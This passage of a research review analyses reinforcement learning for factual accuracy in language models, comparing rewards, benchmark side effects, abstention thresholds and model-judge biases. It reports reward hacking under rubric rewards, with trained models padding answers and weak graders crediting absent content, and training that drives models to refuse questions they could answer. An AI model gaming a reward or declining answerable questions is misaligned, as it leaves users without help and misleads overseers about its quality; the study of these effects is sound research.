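| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 58.0 | 15.4 | 97 | 0.75 |
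| Rubric only | 25.1 | 28.4 | 95 | 0.85 |

By this estimate, claims became somewhat more reliable under all five rewards, including the one that ignored grounding. By the same calculation, the rubric-only model also had a higher share of supported claims on LongFact. These percentages are rough because errors tend to cluster in particular answers. But Wang, Yang and colleagues also found that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than grounding or coverage did.

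The rubric-only model still made more errors than before training, with about 1.4 unsupported claims per answer compared with 0.8. On questions with a document to consult, the compromise made answers both more accurate and more complete, reducing unsupported claims to about 0.5 per answer and raising coverage from 0.60 to 0.75. The grounding-only model made even fewer errors, about 0.2 per answer, but it left out much of what the rubrics required.

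### The missing biographies

The results for biographies written from memory are much worse, and the study doesn't explain them. Before training, Qwen covered 43.9% of the rubric according to one judge and 33.6% according to the other. After training, the highest coverage with any of the five rewards was 8.1% and 1.2%, respectively. Even the rubric-only model, which was rewarded only for coverage, lost almost all of it while making about twice as many claims.

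Wang, Yang and colleagues set these biographies aside because grounding stays near zero, which they attribute to the starting models' limited knowledge. But that can't explain a fall in rubric coverage, because Qwen's starting model covered far more of the rubric before training, when its grounding score on them was about 0.10.

An error in the evaluation seems more likely than training having damaged the model's memory of people's lives. All five trained models scored about equally low, despite very different rewards. The untrained 8B model also scored 9.4% and 1.1%, much like the trained versions of Qwen. Qwen's initial scores also look too good for a 4B model working from memory. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that about 82% of the claims in its biographies were unsupported, which is hard to reconcile with one biography in ten having no unsupported sentences. Perhaps the starting model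 received different prompts or had access to the reference articles.

The answer matters because these biographies make up a quarter of the averages in the main results. Without them, the compromise raises Qwen's coverage from 0.48 to 0.65, instead of from 0.46 to 0.50, and grounding alone lowers it only from 0.48 to 0.43. All of that loss comes from FACTS Grounding, whereas on the 8B model grounding alone reduced coverage on all four sets of questions. But if the fall in biography coverage is real, even the compromise removed most of Qwen's ability to write about people from memory.

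### What each list assumes about a good answer

KLCF rewards answers for covering a checklist of important facts that the starting model can already state correctly. Limiting the checklist to these facts gives the model less incentive to guess. But if the starting model never mentioned a famous person's main achievement, the checklist won't include it, and an answer can count as complete without it. Because the checks use Wikipedia, the checklist also favors facts that an encyclopedia would record.

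The rubric is based on stronger models' judgments of what an answer needs, even if the model in training lacks that knowledge. It is closer than the checklist to what a reader wants and can reveal gaps that the checklist would miss. Without a document to consult, however, a small model may have to invent facts to meet the rubric. Wang, Yang and colleagues checked whether their rubrics were broad enough by testing, on 75 questions, whether the rubrics covered the content of answers from several leading models. This test measures agreement among language models about what to include, which may differ from what the person asking wanted to know.

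*Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes the list of facts from retrieved web pages, which the model can also read while it writes. The reward is the share of listed facts that the answer includes, with a penalty if the answer exceeds a set length. Compared with giving a model the pages without this training, the method raised fact recall on LongFact from 49.6% to 72.8%. On another benchmark, hallucination fell from 37.0% to 20.9%, although the reward had no separate term for accuracy. Without the length penalty, answers grew very long while the reward hardly changed, and fact recall reached only 56.2%. The model doesn't need to guess because the listed facts are all in the pages, but the quality of the list is limited by the quality of the search results.

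Having a language model write the list of criteria introduces errors. *RubricBench* (2026) rates 17.9% of model-written criteria as having low necessity, compared with 7.7% of human-written ones. For one impossible task, the model-written rubric penalized a correct refusal for "missing code" and rewarded an invented solution, while the human-written rubric prioritized feasibility and honesty. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers in which human-written rubrics improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average.

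Even a well-written rubric mostly describes what to include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with rubrics as the only reward. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% penalized faults. When three leading models graded the medical answers, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

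Mahmoud and colleagues got these results with a strong grader. A weaker one, GPT-4o mini, often gave credit for content that wasn't there, for example when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. By the end of training on medical questions, all three reference judges rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o mini had newly credited, up from 39% at the start. Coverage scores can therefore rise without better coverage when the same kind of judge is used for both training and evaluation. Wang, Yang and colleagues used the same judging instructions for both, so some of their coverage gains may come from judging errors. Using two judges in the evaluation reduces this risk, but both could make the same mistakes.

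## Scores in mathematics, reasoning, code and instruction following

An answer key or a short program scores the remaining tests, so a model can't do better on them by padding its answers or pleasing a judge. Most of the evidence comes from Chen, Asai and colleagues, who ran six such tests alongside the two chat benchmarks and two sets of short factual questions. For code they used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add test cases to each problem.

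| Model and training | IFEval | BBH | GSM8K | Minerva | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of all ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, starting model | 87.2 | 62.4 | 92.8 | 80.7 | 83.5 | 67.4 | 61.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.9 | 59.4 | 91.6 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 84.5 | 62.3 | 90.8 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 61.2 |
| Quality judge | 82.2 | 63.1 | 88.1 | 77.7 | 83.8 | 66.3 | 60.6 |
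| VeriScore reward | 88.7 | 61.4 | 92.2 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Binary reward | 85.2 | 66.4 | 93.4 | 82.3 | 86.1 | 67.6 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, starting model | 86.1 | 60.9 | 91.1 | 82.8 | 85.5 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.6 | 59.6 | 91.4 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 65.6 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 81.9 | 63.7 | 90.1 | 82.7 | 85.8 | 66.3 | 58.1 |
| Quality judge | 74.3 | 58.1 | 87.0 | 82.1 | 85.9 | 66.2 | 56.7 |
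| VeriScore reward | 86.0 | 59.1 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 84.5 | 66.2 | 57.5 |
| Binary reward | 84.7 | 58.5 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 65.0 | 58.2 |

After training with the binary reward, the 8B model did better on five of the six tests and worse only on IFEval. The 4B model improved only on Minerva and did worse on the other five. A reader could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two models about whether factuality training improves reasoning.

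### Which changes exceed chance

HumanEval has 164 problems, so a score of 83.5% has a standard error of √(0.835 × 0.165 / 164), or 2.9 percentage points. The standard error of a change in score is larger because both scores are uncertain. The table gives this error for each test, assuming that the two scores are independent and that Chen, Asai and colleagues used the full standard test sets.

| Test | Problems | Standard error of a change (points) | Change, 8B | Change, 4B |
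|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | about 500 | 2.2 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| BBH | 6,511 | 0.8 | +4.0 | −2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.0 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Minerva | 272 | 3.3 | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.0 | +2.6 | −0.9 |
| MBPP | 378 | 3.4 | +0.2 | −0.7 |

These standard errors are somewhat too large, because both models answer the same problems and much of the chance variation cancels out. If one HumanEval problem in ten switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the change would be about 2.5 points. The HumanEval scores must also be averages over several attempts per problem, since no whole number of correct answers out of 164 gives 86.1%. Even so, a real loss of four or five points in coding could look like chance variation.

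Only the BBH changes clearly exceed sampling error, and they go in opposite directions. The other training methods also changed BBH scores without any pattern. DPO left the 8B model's score almost unchanged and raised the 4B model's by 2.8 points, while training with the quality judge raised the 8B model's score slightly and lowered the 4B model's by 2.8. Two training runs with the same reward might differ this much by chance, and the published table has only one figure per method. The score could also shift if the model changed how it writes its final answer, even if its reasoning did not change.

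Nine of the ten trained models scored lower on IFEval than their starting models. The losses are small and within sampling error, but such a consistent pattern may not be due to chance. Further training of almost any kind may slightly weaken a model's ability to follow explicit instructions. The binary reward could also lower scores because it shortened answers in chat, and some IFEval prompts set a minimum length. A breakdown by type of instruction would show whether those prompts account for the loss.

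The binary reward raised the 8B model's average score on the six tests by 1.2 points and lowered the 4B model's by 0.8, with a standard error of about 1.1 for each change. A broad loss of several points is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The VeriScore reward lowered the average by 0.4 points for the 8B model and 0.5 for the 4B model. There is no good evidence that the binary reward harms these skills less than VeriScore does.

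### What lowers the ten-test average

Under the VeriScore reward, the 8B model's average score on the ten tests fell from 61.6 to 59.6, which Chen, Asai and colleagues describe as clear degradation. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard account for 16.3 of the 19.8 points lost in total, or about four-fifths. Scores on the other eight tests fell by an average of only 0.4 points. The overall average therefore fell mostly because open-ended chat quality declined, and it is a poor measure of change in mathematics or code.

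The same calculation gives a different answer for the 4B model, which lost 11.6 points in total under VeriScore. The chat benchmarks account for 4.2 of those points, the two sets of short factual questions for 4.4, and BBH for 1.8.

The 8B model's higher average under the binary reward does not show a general improvement, because the unexplained gain on BBH accounts for 4.0 of the 6.4 points by which its scores rose in total.

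The quality judge lowered scores on GSM8K and IFEval more than either factuality reward did. On GSM8K, the 8B model's score fell from 92.8% to 88.1%, which increased its share of wrong answers by about two-thirds, and the 4B model's score fell by 4.1 points. Both losses are around four standard errors or more. On IFEval, the models' scores fell by 5.0 and 11.8 points, perhaps because a judge that gives higher scores to elaborate answers trains a model to exceed word limits or ignore required formats.

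Chen, Asai and colleagues write that all methods show "minimal performance change" on reasoning and coding, which doesn't fit the judge's effect on GSM8K. Replacing a general quality reward with a factuality reward might therefore better preserve arithmetic and instruction following.

### The rule for stopping training

Stopping once any of the ten tests falls by more than 10% is a much stricter rule for some tests than for others. If Chen, Asai and colleagues measure the drop relative to the starting score, as percentages elsewhere in their paper suggest, the 8B model can lose only 1.9 points on Arena-Hard but 9.3 points on GSM8K. A 9.3-point loss would more than double its share of wrong answers on GSM8K.

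The rule probably had little effect on the binary-reward models in the table. The 8B model's largest relative loss was 4.3%, on Arena-Hard, and the 4B model's was 3.9%, on BBH. Training with this reward typically ran to its planned length of about 2,000 steps, so the small changes in mathematics and code don't seem to come from stopping training just before a collapse.

Stopping training when a score drops weakens a claim that the reward does no harm to these skills, because longer training might still harm them. Developers who do this also use the same tests to choose the model and to report its quality. Choosing among saved versions tends to favor those with lucky scores, so a fresh set of tests would give a fairer estimate.

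The rule matters more for VeriScore because its mild effect on mathematics and code was measured after only about half as much training. A full-length run might have done more harm.

Chen, Asai and colleagues don't seem to have applied the limit strictly either. Their table includes the 4B model trained on the judge's ratings, whose IFEval score is nearly 14% below its starting point.

### Why these skills might survive

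Chen, Asai and colleagues suggest that mathematical and coding ability stays intact because the training prompts rarely involve these tasks, and because the tasks depend more on structured reasoning than on recalling facts. This is plausible but incomplete. Training with the quality judge apparently used the same prompts, yet it made both models worse at grade-school arithmetic, so what the reward encourages must also matter.

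A second possibility is that factuality training changes the model too little to disturb other skills. Under the binary reward, a group of answers that all pass or all fail produces no update. A judge's ratings from 0 to 10 usually differ a little within a group, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even small differences produce full-sized advantages. But VeriScore's continuous scores have the same effect, and VeriScore training barely changed GSM8K scores. The number of updates therefore matters less than their direction, unless VeriScore's shorter training explains the difference.

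*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* offers some indirect evidence of how much training changes a model. Its main models trained without a KL penalty, yet the 14B model's KL divergence from its pretrained starting point settled at only about 0.005. If this is an average per token, as such figures usually are, it adds up to about 3.5 over a 700-token response, and the trained model would typically give its own responses about 30 times the probability that the starting model gave them. A small divergence per token can therefore go with very different answers. The Baidu team didn't test whether the model kept its mathematical ability.

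The KL penalty is the third possible explanation, although it applies only to the training prompts. The judge-trained models presumably had the same penalty, and their GSM8K scores still fell. Measuring GSM8K at different penalty strengths would show how much the penalty protects that score, but the published comparison of penalties reports results for AlpacaEval and hallucination.

### Results from short-answer and mixed training

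Other researchers have measured mathematics scores after factuality training, but mostly after training on short answers. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used short factual questions, with a reward that adds the share of supported facts in the model's written reasoning to scores for the final answer and correct formatting. Ren, Qiao and colleagues also retrained the same models with *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a method developed for short questions. TruthRL gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Its main results cover only factual questions.

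In a third experiment, *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined training on short questions, long answers and mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no solution. This group, from Peking University and Xiaomi, is separate from the Wang, Yang and colleagues who tested rubrics. A long answer earned a reward of 1 only if a judge found every claim supported, minus small penalties for bad formatting and for saying too little. In one version the judge checked only the final answer, and in the other it also checked a summary of the reasoning.

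These studies used the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition with 30 problems a year. GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of GPQA and has 198 questions. All scores are percentages.

| Training | Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowRL, short answers | Skywork-OR1-7B | – | 26.7 → 36.7 | 37.4 → 42.4 |
| KnowRL, short answers | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | – | 30.0 → 33.3 | 40.9 → 36.9 |
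| TruthRL, short answers | Skywork-OR1-7B | – | 26.7 → 26.7 | 37.4 → 39.4 |
| TruthRL, short answers | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | – | 30.0 → 26.7 | 40.9 → 39.4 |
| Mixed, final answer checked | MiMo-7B | 49.2 → 66.6 | 39.2 → 49.2 | – |
| Mixed, reasoning summary also checked | MiMo-7B | 49.2 → 65.0 | 39.2 → 52.5 | – |
| Mixed, final answer checked | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 → 55.0 | 50.0 → 43.3 | – |
| Mixed, reasoning summary also checked | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 → 62.5 | 50.0 → 47.5 | – |

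KnowRL's ten-point gain on AIME means that Skywork solved 11 problems instead of 8. Ren and colleagues got the same 11 without training, by prompting the model to criticize and revise its own answer. The two changes on GPQA Diamond, a gain and a loss, are each about one standard error. These results are consistent with no effect, but they are too noisy to exclude a moderate one.

Ren and colleagues also used OlympiadBench, a collection of competition problems in mathematics and physics. One model's average score rose from 4.7% to 5.8%, and the other's from 7.2% to 7.6%. These scores are oddly low for models that solve more than a quarter of the AIME problems. A limit on answer length or a strict answer format may have lowered them, in which case the test would be a poor way to detect lost skill. Ren and colleagues trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set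 of additions, and this may have limited side effects in a way full training would not.

The mixed-training results are easier to distinguish from chance. The published scores are consistent with four attempts at each problem, or 240 attempts over the two years. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of a change would be about 4.6 points. MiMo's average gain of roughly 14 points is about three times that, and its training on mathematics problems is the obvious explanation.

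Qwen3-4B received the same training and lost 7.1 points in one version and 1.3 in the other, but neither loss is large enough to establish a decline. The Xiaomi team calls the result a notable decline and suggests that the model lost some of what it had learned because the team's training data were worse than those used by Qwen's developers. Their conclusion that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions doesn't harm other tasks is no better supported, since the added mathematics training could hide a loss.

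Qwen3-4B is also one of the two models that Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with their binary reward. They used a KL penalty, which the Xiaomi team removed, and no special mathematics data. The model's mathematics scores hardly changed. The penalty may not be the reason for the difference between the two teams' results, because AIME is much harder than GSM8K and leaves more room for a strong model's score to drop.

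Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, report fewer hallucinations and higher accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Their method checks each reasoning step against supplied evidence and adjusts the advantage of individual tokens, instead of giving every token the advantage of the whole answer. Because this reward acts directly on reasoning, the improvement in mathematics doesn't show that rewarding accurate long answers is harmless.

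Several major studies of long answers did not test mathematics or code. These include the study by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, which also leaves out IFEval. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo and colleagues trained each of five models twice, once with the binary reward and once with a VeriScore reward that included the detail and relevance terms, but their wider tests covered short factual questions, GPQA and open-ended chat. Running GSM8K, HumanEval and IFEval on those ten trained models would show whether the full VeriScore reward affects these skills differently from the binary one.

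## Saying "I don't know" and answering short factual questions

Under the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues, "I don't know" earns the full reward because it makes no claim that could be wrong. In training on short factual questions, usually only a correct answer earns the high reward, so guessing never scores lower than declining to answer. When Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward like that, it almost entirely stopped declining to answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, correct answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, but wrong ones rose from 53.1% to 63.3%.

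### When declining pays

Suppose a correct answer earns a, a wrong one b, and declining d. A model with probability p of being right expects p·a + (1 − p)·b from answering, so declining pays more when

p < (d − b) / (a − b)

KnowRL gives a reward of +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model has probability p of being right, an attempt earns 3p − 1 on average, leaving aside the separate rewards for formatting and reasoning. Declining therefore earns a higher reward on average when p is below 2/3.

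| Reward | Correct | Wrong | Declining | Declining pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (never) |
| TruthRL | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each threshold implies a judgment about how much harm errors do. KnowRL rewards a correct answer 1 point more than declining and a wrong answer 2 points less, which suits a user for whom an error does twice as much harm as a correct answer does good. Wei, Yang and colleagues argue that in law and medicine, a model that reliably declines can be more trustworthy than a more accurate one that often makes things up. But someone who can check a guess in a few seconds would probably rather have the guess.

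*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the threshold rule by training two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and varying only the reward for declining to answer. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite 2B: correct (%) | Granite 2B: declined (%) | Qwen 4B: correct (%) | Qwen 4B: declined (%) |
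|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 0 | 60.6 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 78 | 55.7 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 41 |

The questions have four options, so a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. At the lowest reward for declining, declining is therefore never better than guessing, and neither model declined. At the highest reward, the Granite model declined every question, including those it could have answered correctly. That is the best policy for a model that gets about half its answers right but can't tell which half. Qwen was more selective, and 82% of the answers it gave were correct. The test set had only about 100 questions, but these differences are far too large to be due to chance.

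### Too many refusals, or none

The threshold rule describes which choice earns more reward on average, but GRPO compares answers only within a group. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an "abstention trap" that results. If a group contains six wrong answers and two refusals, the refusals score above average under any reward that ranks refusing above being wrong. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the push toward refusing is equally strong however small the difference in reward. Gao and colleagues found that groups like this outnumber those that contain both a refusal and a correct answer. Early training therefore mostly teaches the model to refuse, and the habit can spread to questions it could have answered.

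They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with TruthRL's reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 11.5%, and correct answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. On biomedical questions, which the model was not trained on, correct answers fell much further, from 55.8% to 39.0%. Wei, Yang and colleagues had used the same reward and model and found a smaller drop in correct answers, from 32.1% to 31.0% on average.

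KARL rewards declining only when every attempt in the group is wrong, and penalizes it otherwise. Its first stage uses an accuracy-only reward for some of the questions. Correct answers rose to 42.7% on Natural Questions and 57.7% on the biomedical set, but the model also gave more wrong answers than with TruthRL's reward. A single lucky guess means that declining is penalized for the whole group. With eight attempts, a question that the model gets right only 10% of the time would count as answerable 57% of the time.

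The opposite problem arises when a model almost never declines to answer before training, because GRPO can reinforce only responses the model samples. Jha and colleagues' Granite model declined 0.03% of mathematics problems before training and none afterward, even though declining earned a higher reward than a wrong answer.

When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, four runs ended with the model declining about 97% to 100% of the training questions, while a fifth ended at 0.2%. The fifth run combined a low learning rate with an initial supervised stage. In a separate check, such a stage cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7%, which would leave few refusals for reinforcement learning to reward. Even with the supervised stage, the model collapsed into refusals when the learning rate was ten times higher. A reward that favors declining therefore doesn't by itself determine how often the trained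 model will decline.

Ren and colleagues also tried penalizing refusals as heavily as wrong answers. The model then declined 20.3% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 40.7% under the normal reward. Its refusals rose early in training, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the penalty for wrong answers, but this explanation is incomplete because refusals received the same penalty. Later the model went back to guessing, as the threshold rule predicts.

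### Withheld answers and lost knowledge

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on short questions in two ways. In the first test, they prompted it to say "I don't know" when uncertain. In the second, they required it to give its best guess. The shares of correct answers in the first test can be calculated from the published error rates and accuracies.

| Result (%) | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
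|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4 | 18.0 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| Declined | 8.4 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 27.5 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 60.9 |
| Accuracy when made to answer | 20.2 | 20.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 |

On PopQA, the trained model gave 2.4 fewer correct answers and 44.4 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If it had declined equally often but at random, it would have lost about 10 correct answers. On GPQA, it gave 4.6 fewer correct answers and 21.7 fewer wrong ones, which is a less favorable trade but still much better than random refusal, which would have lost about 13 correct answers. Most users would accept the trade on PopQA unless they valued a correct answer many times more than avoiding an error.

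The first test can't show whether correct answers fell because the model forgot some facts or because it declined to state facts it still knew. Making the model answer every question distinguishes the two, because accuracy would still fall if it had forgotten the facts. Accuracy didn't fall on either test when the model had to answer, so it had been withholding answers it still knew.

The two tests together also suggest that the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly 5% of the PopQA answers and 17% of the GPQA answers it withheld would have been correct. The GPQA figure is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so chance or a change in the other answers probably affected it.

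The forced-answer test would miss a small loss of knowledge. The PopQA percentages are consistent with a sample of 500 questions, so the standard error of a change in accuracy is about 2.5 points. Qwen3-4B scored 16.4% on PopQA both before and after training with the binary reward, and its GPQA score fell from 44.2% to 42.6%. Neither result suggests the model forgot much.

With the binary reward, the threshold is 1 and declining is never worse than answering, so a model trained only to maximize this reward could decline every question. The KL penalty works against this because it favors keeping the relative odds of the answers that pass. The refusals are therefore selective, becoming much more common only on questions the model usually gets wrong. Chen, Asai and colleagues similarly argue that keeping confident correct answers and declining the rest earns the reward with the least change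 to the model.

These refusal rates depend on a prompt that invites the model to decline, so they don't show how often it would decline an ordinary question from a user.

### Short answers after long-answer training

Amatya and colleagues asked plain questions, without inviting the model to decline. They retrained a model using the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which rewards precision and relevance in long answers. The model did badly on TruthfulQA and became much more likely to guess on SimpleQA.

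| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: correct | TruthfulQA: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.034 | 0.812 | 0.416 | 0.108 |
| After the supervised stage | 0.054 | 0.416 | 0.236 | 0.365 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.052 | 0.414 | 0.231 | 0.368 |

The starting model declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, and training made it decline much less often. Per 1,000 questions, the final model gave 18 more correct answers and 380 more wrong ones, so its overall accuracy score would improve despite the added errors.

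On TruthfulQA, the model declined to answer more often, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted also fell, from 46.6% to 36.6%, so declining more often doesn't alone explain the fall in overall accuracy. Either the model was declining questions it could have answered, or its remaining answers had become worse. A test that requires the model to answer every question would help distinguish these explanations. Regrading with a different judge changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels for some models, but the large drop remained.

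In this experiment, the supervised stage had already lowered TruthfulQA accuracy to 0.236 before reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning did not cause the loss. The reinforcement stage turned 38 wrong answers into correct ones and 42 correct answers into wrong ones, almost no net change, though a full-length stage might have had other effects. Someone who compared only the starting and final models would wrongly attribute the loss to the reward. Amatya and colleagues connect the loss to a change in output format, and the trained model's SimpleQA answers were nearly five times as long as the starting model's.

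### A higher score with fewer correct answers

Accuracy on attempted questions can rise simply because the model attempts fewer questions. Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL's released model on 500 SimpleQA questions, using the original scoring method.

| Result on 500 questions | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 10.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.00% | 5.71% |

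The reported score nearly tripled, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two, so the higher score doesn't mean the model could answer more questions. It attempted only 35 questions after training, so one more correct answer would have raised its score to 8.6%. The model did become safer in one sense, since its wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33.

After training with FLAME, a Llama model declined to answer SimpleQA questions more often. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. Reporting the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers together helps readers avoid mistaking more declining for more knowledge. A score from a test where the model must answer every question shows whether it still has the knowledge.

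### Refusing a long answer

A model either answers a short question or declines, but a long answer may contain 20 facts the model knows and five it doesn't, so refusing the whole request discards useful information. Luo and colleagues included models trained to abstain as baselines on five sets of long-form questions. These baselines draw on earlier methods such as R-Tuning, which uses supervised training to teach a model to say "I don't know" when it lacks knowledge. The baseline results show how much frequent refusal hurts long answers, not the effect of a particular factuality reward.

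| Model | F1: before → after | Precision (%): before → after | Recall (%): before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 → 37.9 | 55.1 → 40.4 | 75.0 → 41.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 → 30.2 | 60.2 → 32.5 | 79.4 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 → 44.2 | 62.7 → 47.3 | 79.9 → 47.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 → 24.2 | 62.9 → 26.7 | 67.7 → 25.4 |

Luo and colleagues attribute the drop in F1 to models being less helpful when they refuse to answer. The fall in recall fits that explanation. Precision should rise when a model declines the hardest questions, but it fell too, probably because a refusal contains no claims and counts as zero precision. If refusals account for all of Qwen3-4B's lost recall, it refused about 45% of the prompts, and its precision on the rest was about 73%, up from 55%. The answers it did give may well have been more accurate, although the questions it answered were probably also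 easier.

F1 also scores an admission of ignorance as zero. Before training, Qwen3-4B's biographies averaged an F1 of 35, though only 26% of their claims were supported. Many readers would prefer the admission to such a biography, so the drop in F1 overstates the harm on subjects the model knows little about. The drop reflects the harm more accurately on familiar subjects, where refusing withholds mostly correct information.

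A model can also decline part of a request, for example by describing a person's career but saying it doesn't know their birthplace. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that their trained models acknowledge uncertainty about particular facts in long answers. They measured refusal rates only on short questions, so it isn't clear how often the models do this or whether they express uncertainty about the right facts.

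## How well the claims of unchanged helpfulness hold up

Most claims that factuality training leaves helpfulness intact rely on win rates, and language models judged nearly all of the comparisons. The claims are therefore only as reliable as those models' judgments of which answer is better. They should also hold when other researchers repeat the training, which two groups have tried.

### What a model judge rewards

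Chen, Asai and colleagues show two answers to the same instruction, one of which contains a factual error. Their quality judge scored the flawed answer lower, but apparently because it was less detailed. Correcting the error raised its score by only 0.1. That is a hundredth of the judge's 0-to-10 scale, or a tenth if the example uses scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is a single example, and other errors may lower the score more.

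A change that barely affects the judge's score has little effect on training. Suppose the judge gives four answers 8, 7, 7 and 6. If correcting an error in one of the middle answers adds 0.1 points to its score, its advantage rises from 0 to about 0.11. If adding a paragraph earns it one point instead, its advantage rises to about 0.90, whether or not the paragraph is true.

Training on the judge's ratings alone raised the hallucination rate in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4% for Qwen3-8B and by about two points for Qwen3-4B. On short questions, both models gave slightly fewer wrong answers. Short answers leave no room for elaboration, so the training more likely encouraged the models to elaborate beyond what they knew than made them less truthful in general.

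Other judges also favor detail. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists traits that predict which of two answers a language-model judge will choose. Assertiveness predicted the choice 64.9% of the time, elaboration 64.7%, detail 63.5% and verbosity 58.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. These traits tend to occur together, so the figures don't show which ones the judges respond to. But detail predicted the choice better than verbosity did, which suggests that length bias is partly a preference for content. If so, a model that drops doubtful details could lose comparisons even after a correction for length. It may win some back by admitting what it doesn't know, since acknowledging limitations also predicted being chosen, 58.5% of the time.

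*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes the related risk that an LLM judge may give extra credit for references to research or experts, even invented ones. A model that stops inventing references would lose that credit.

### Whether judges and people notice errors

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, directly tested how well judges detect factual errors. They had GPT-4o mini write two long answers to each prompt in a set from LongFact, then planted factual errors in one answer. The table shows how often each judge preferred the answer without planted errors.

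| Judge | Preferred the answer without planted errors (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked simply for the better answer | 63 |
| GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's instructions | 78 |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt, with web fact-checking | 81 |
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard's instructions, with web fact-checking | 80 |
| People, leaving out ties | 77 |

GPT-4o scored 15 points higher with Arena-Hard's longer instructions, which tell the judge to write its own answer first. Two experiments that both use a GPT-4o judge may therefore differ greatly in how much errors count. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used AlpacaEval's template, which doesn't ask the judge to write an answer first.

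These results also change how to interpret a win rate of 50%. If factuality training only removed errors like the planted ones, even the weakest judge in the table would prefer the trained model about 63% of the time. In the experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, yet the win rate was only 54.4%, and close to 50% on four of the six test sets.

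One possible reason is that the judge missed most of the errors. Many unsupported claims are unconfirmed rather than false, and mistakes about obscure people are hard to spot without a search. The other is that the answers got worse in some respect, and the gain in accuracy hid it. A win rate can't separate these explanations, but researchers could by correcting the errors in both models' answers before showing them to the judge, so that only the other differences remained.

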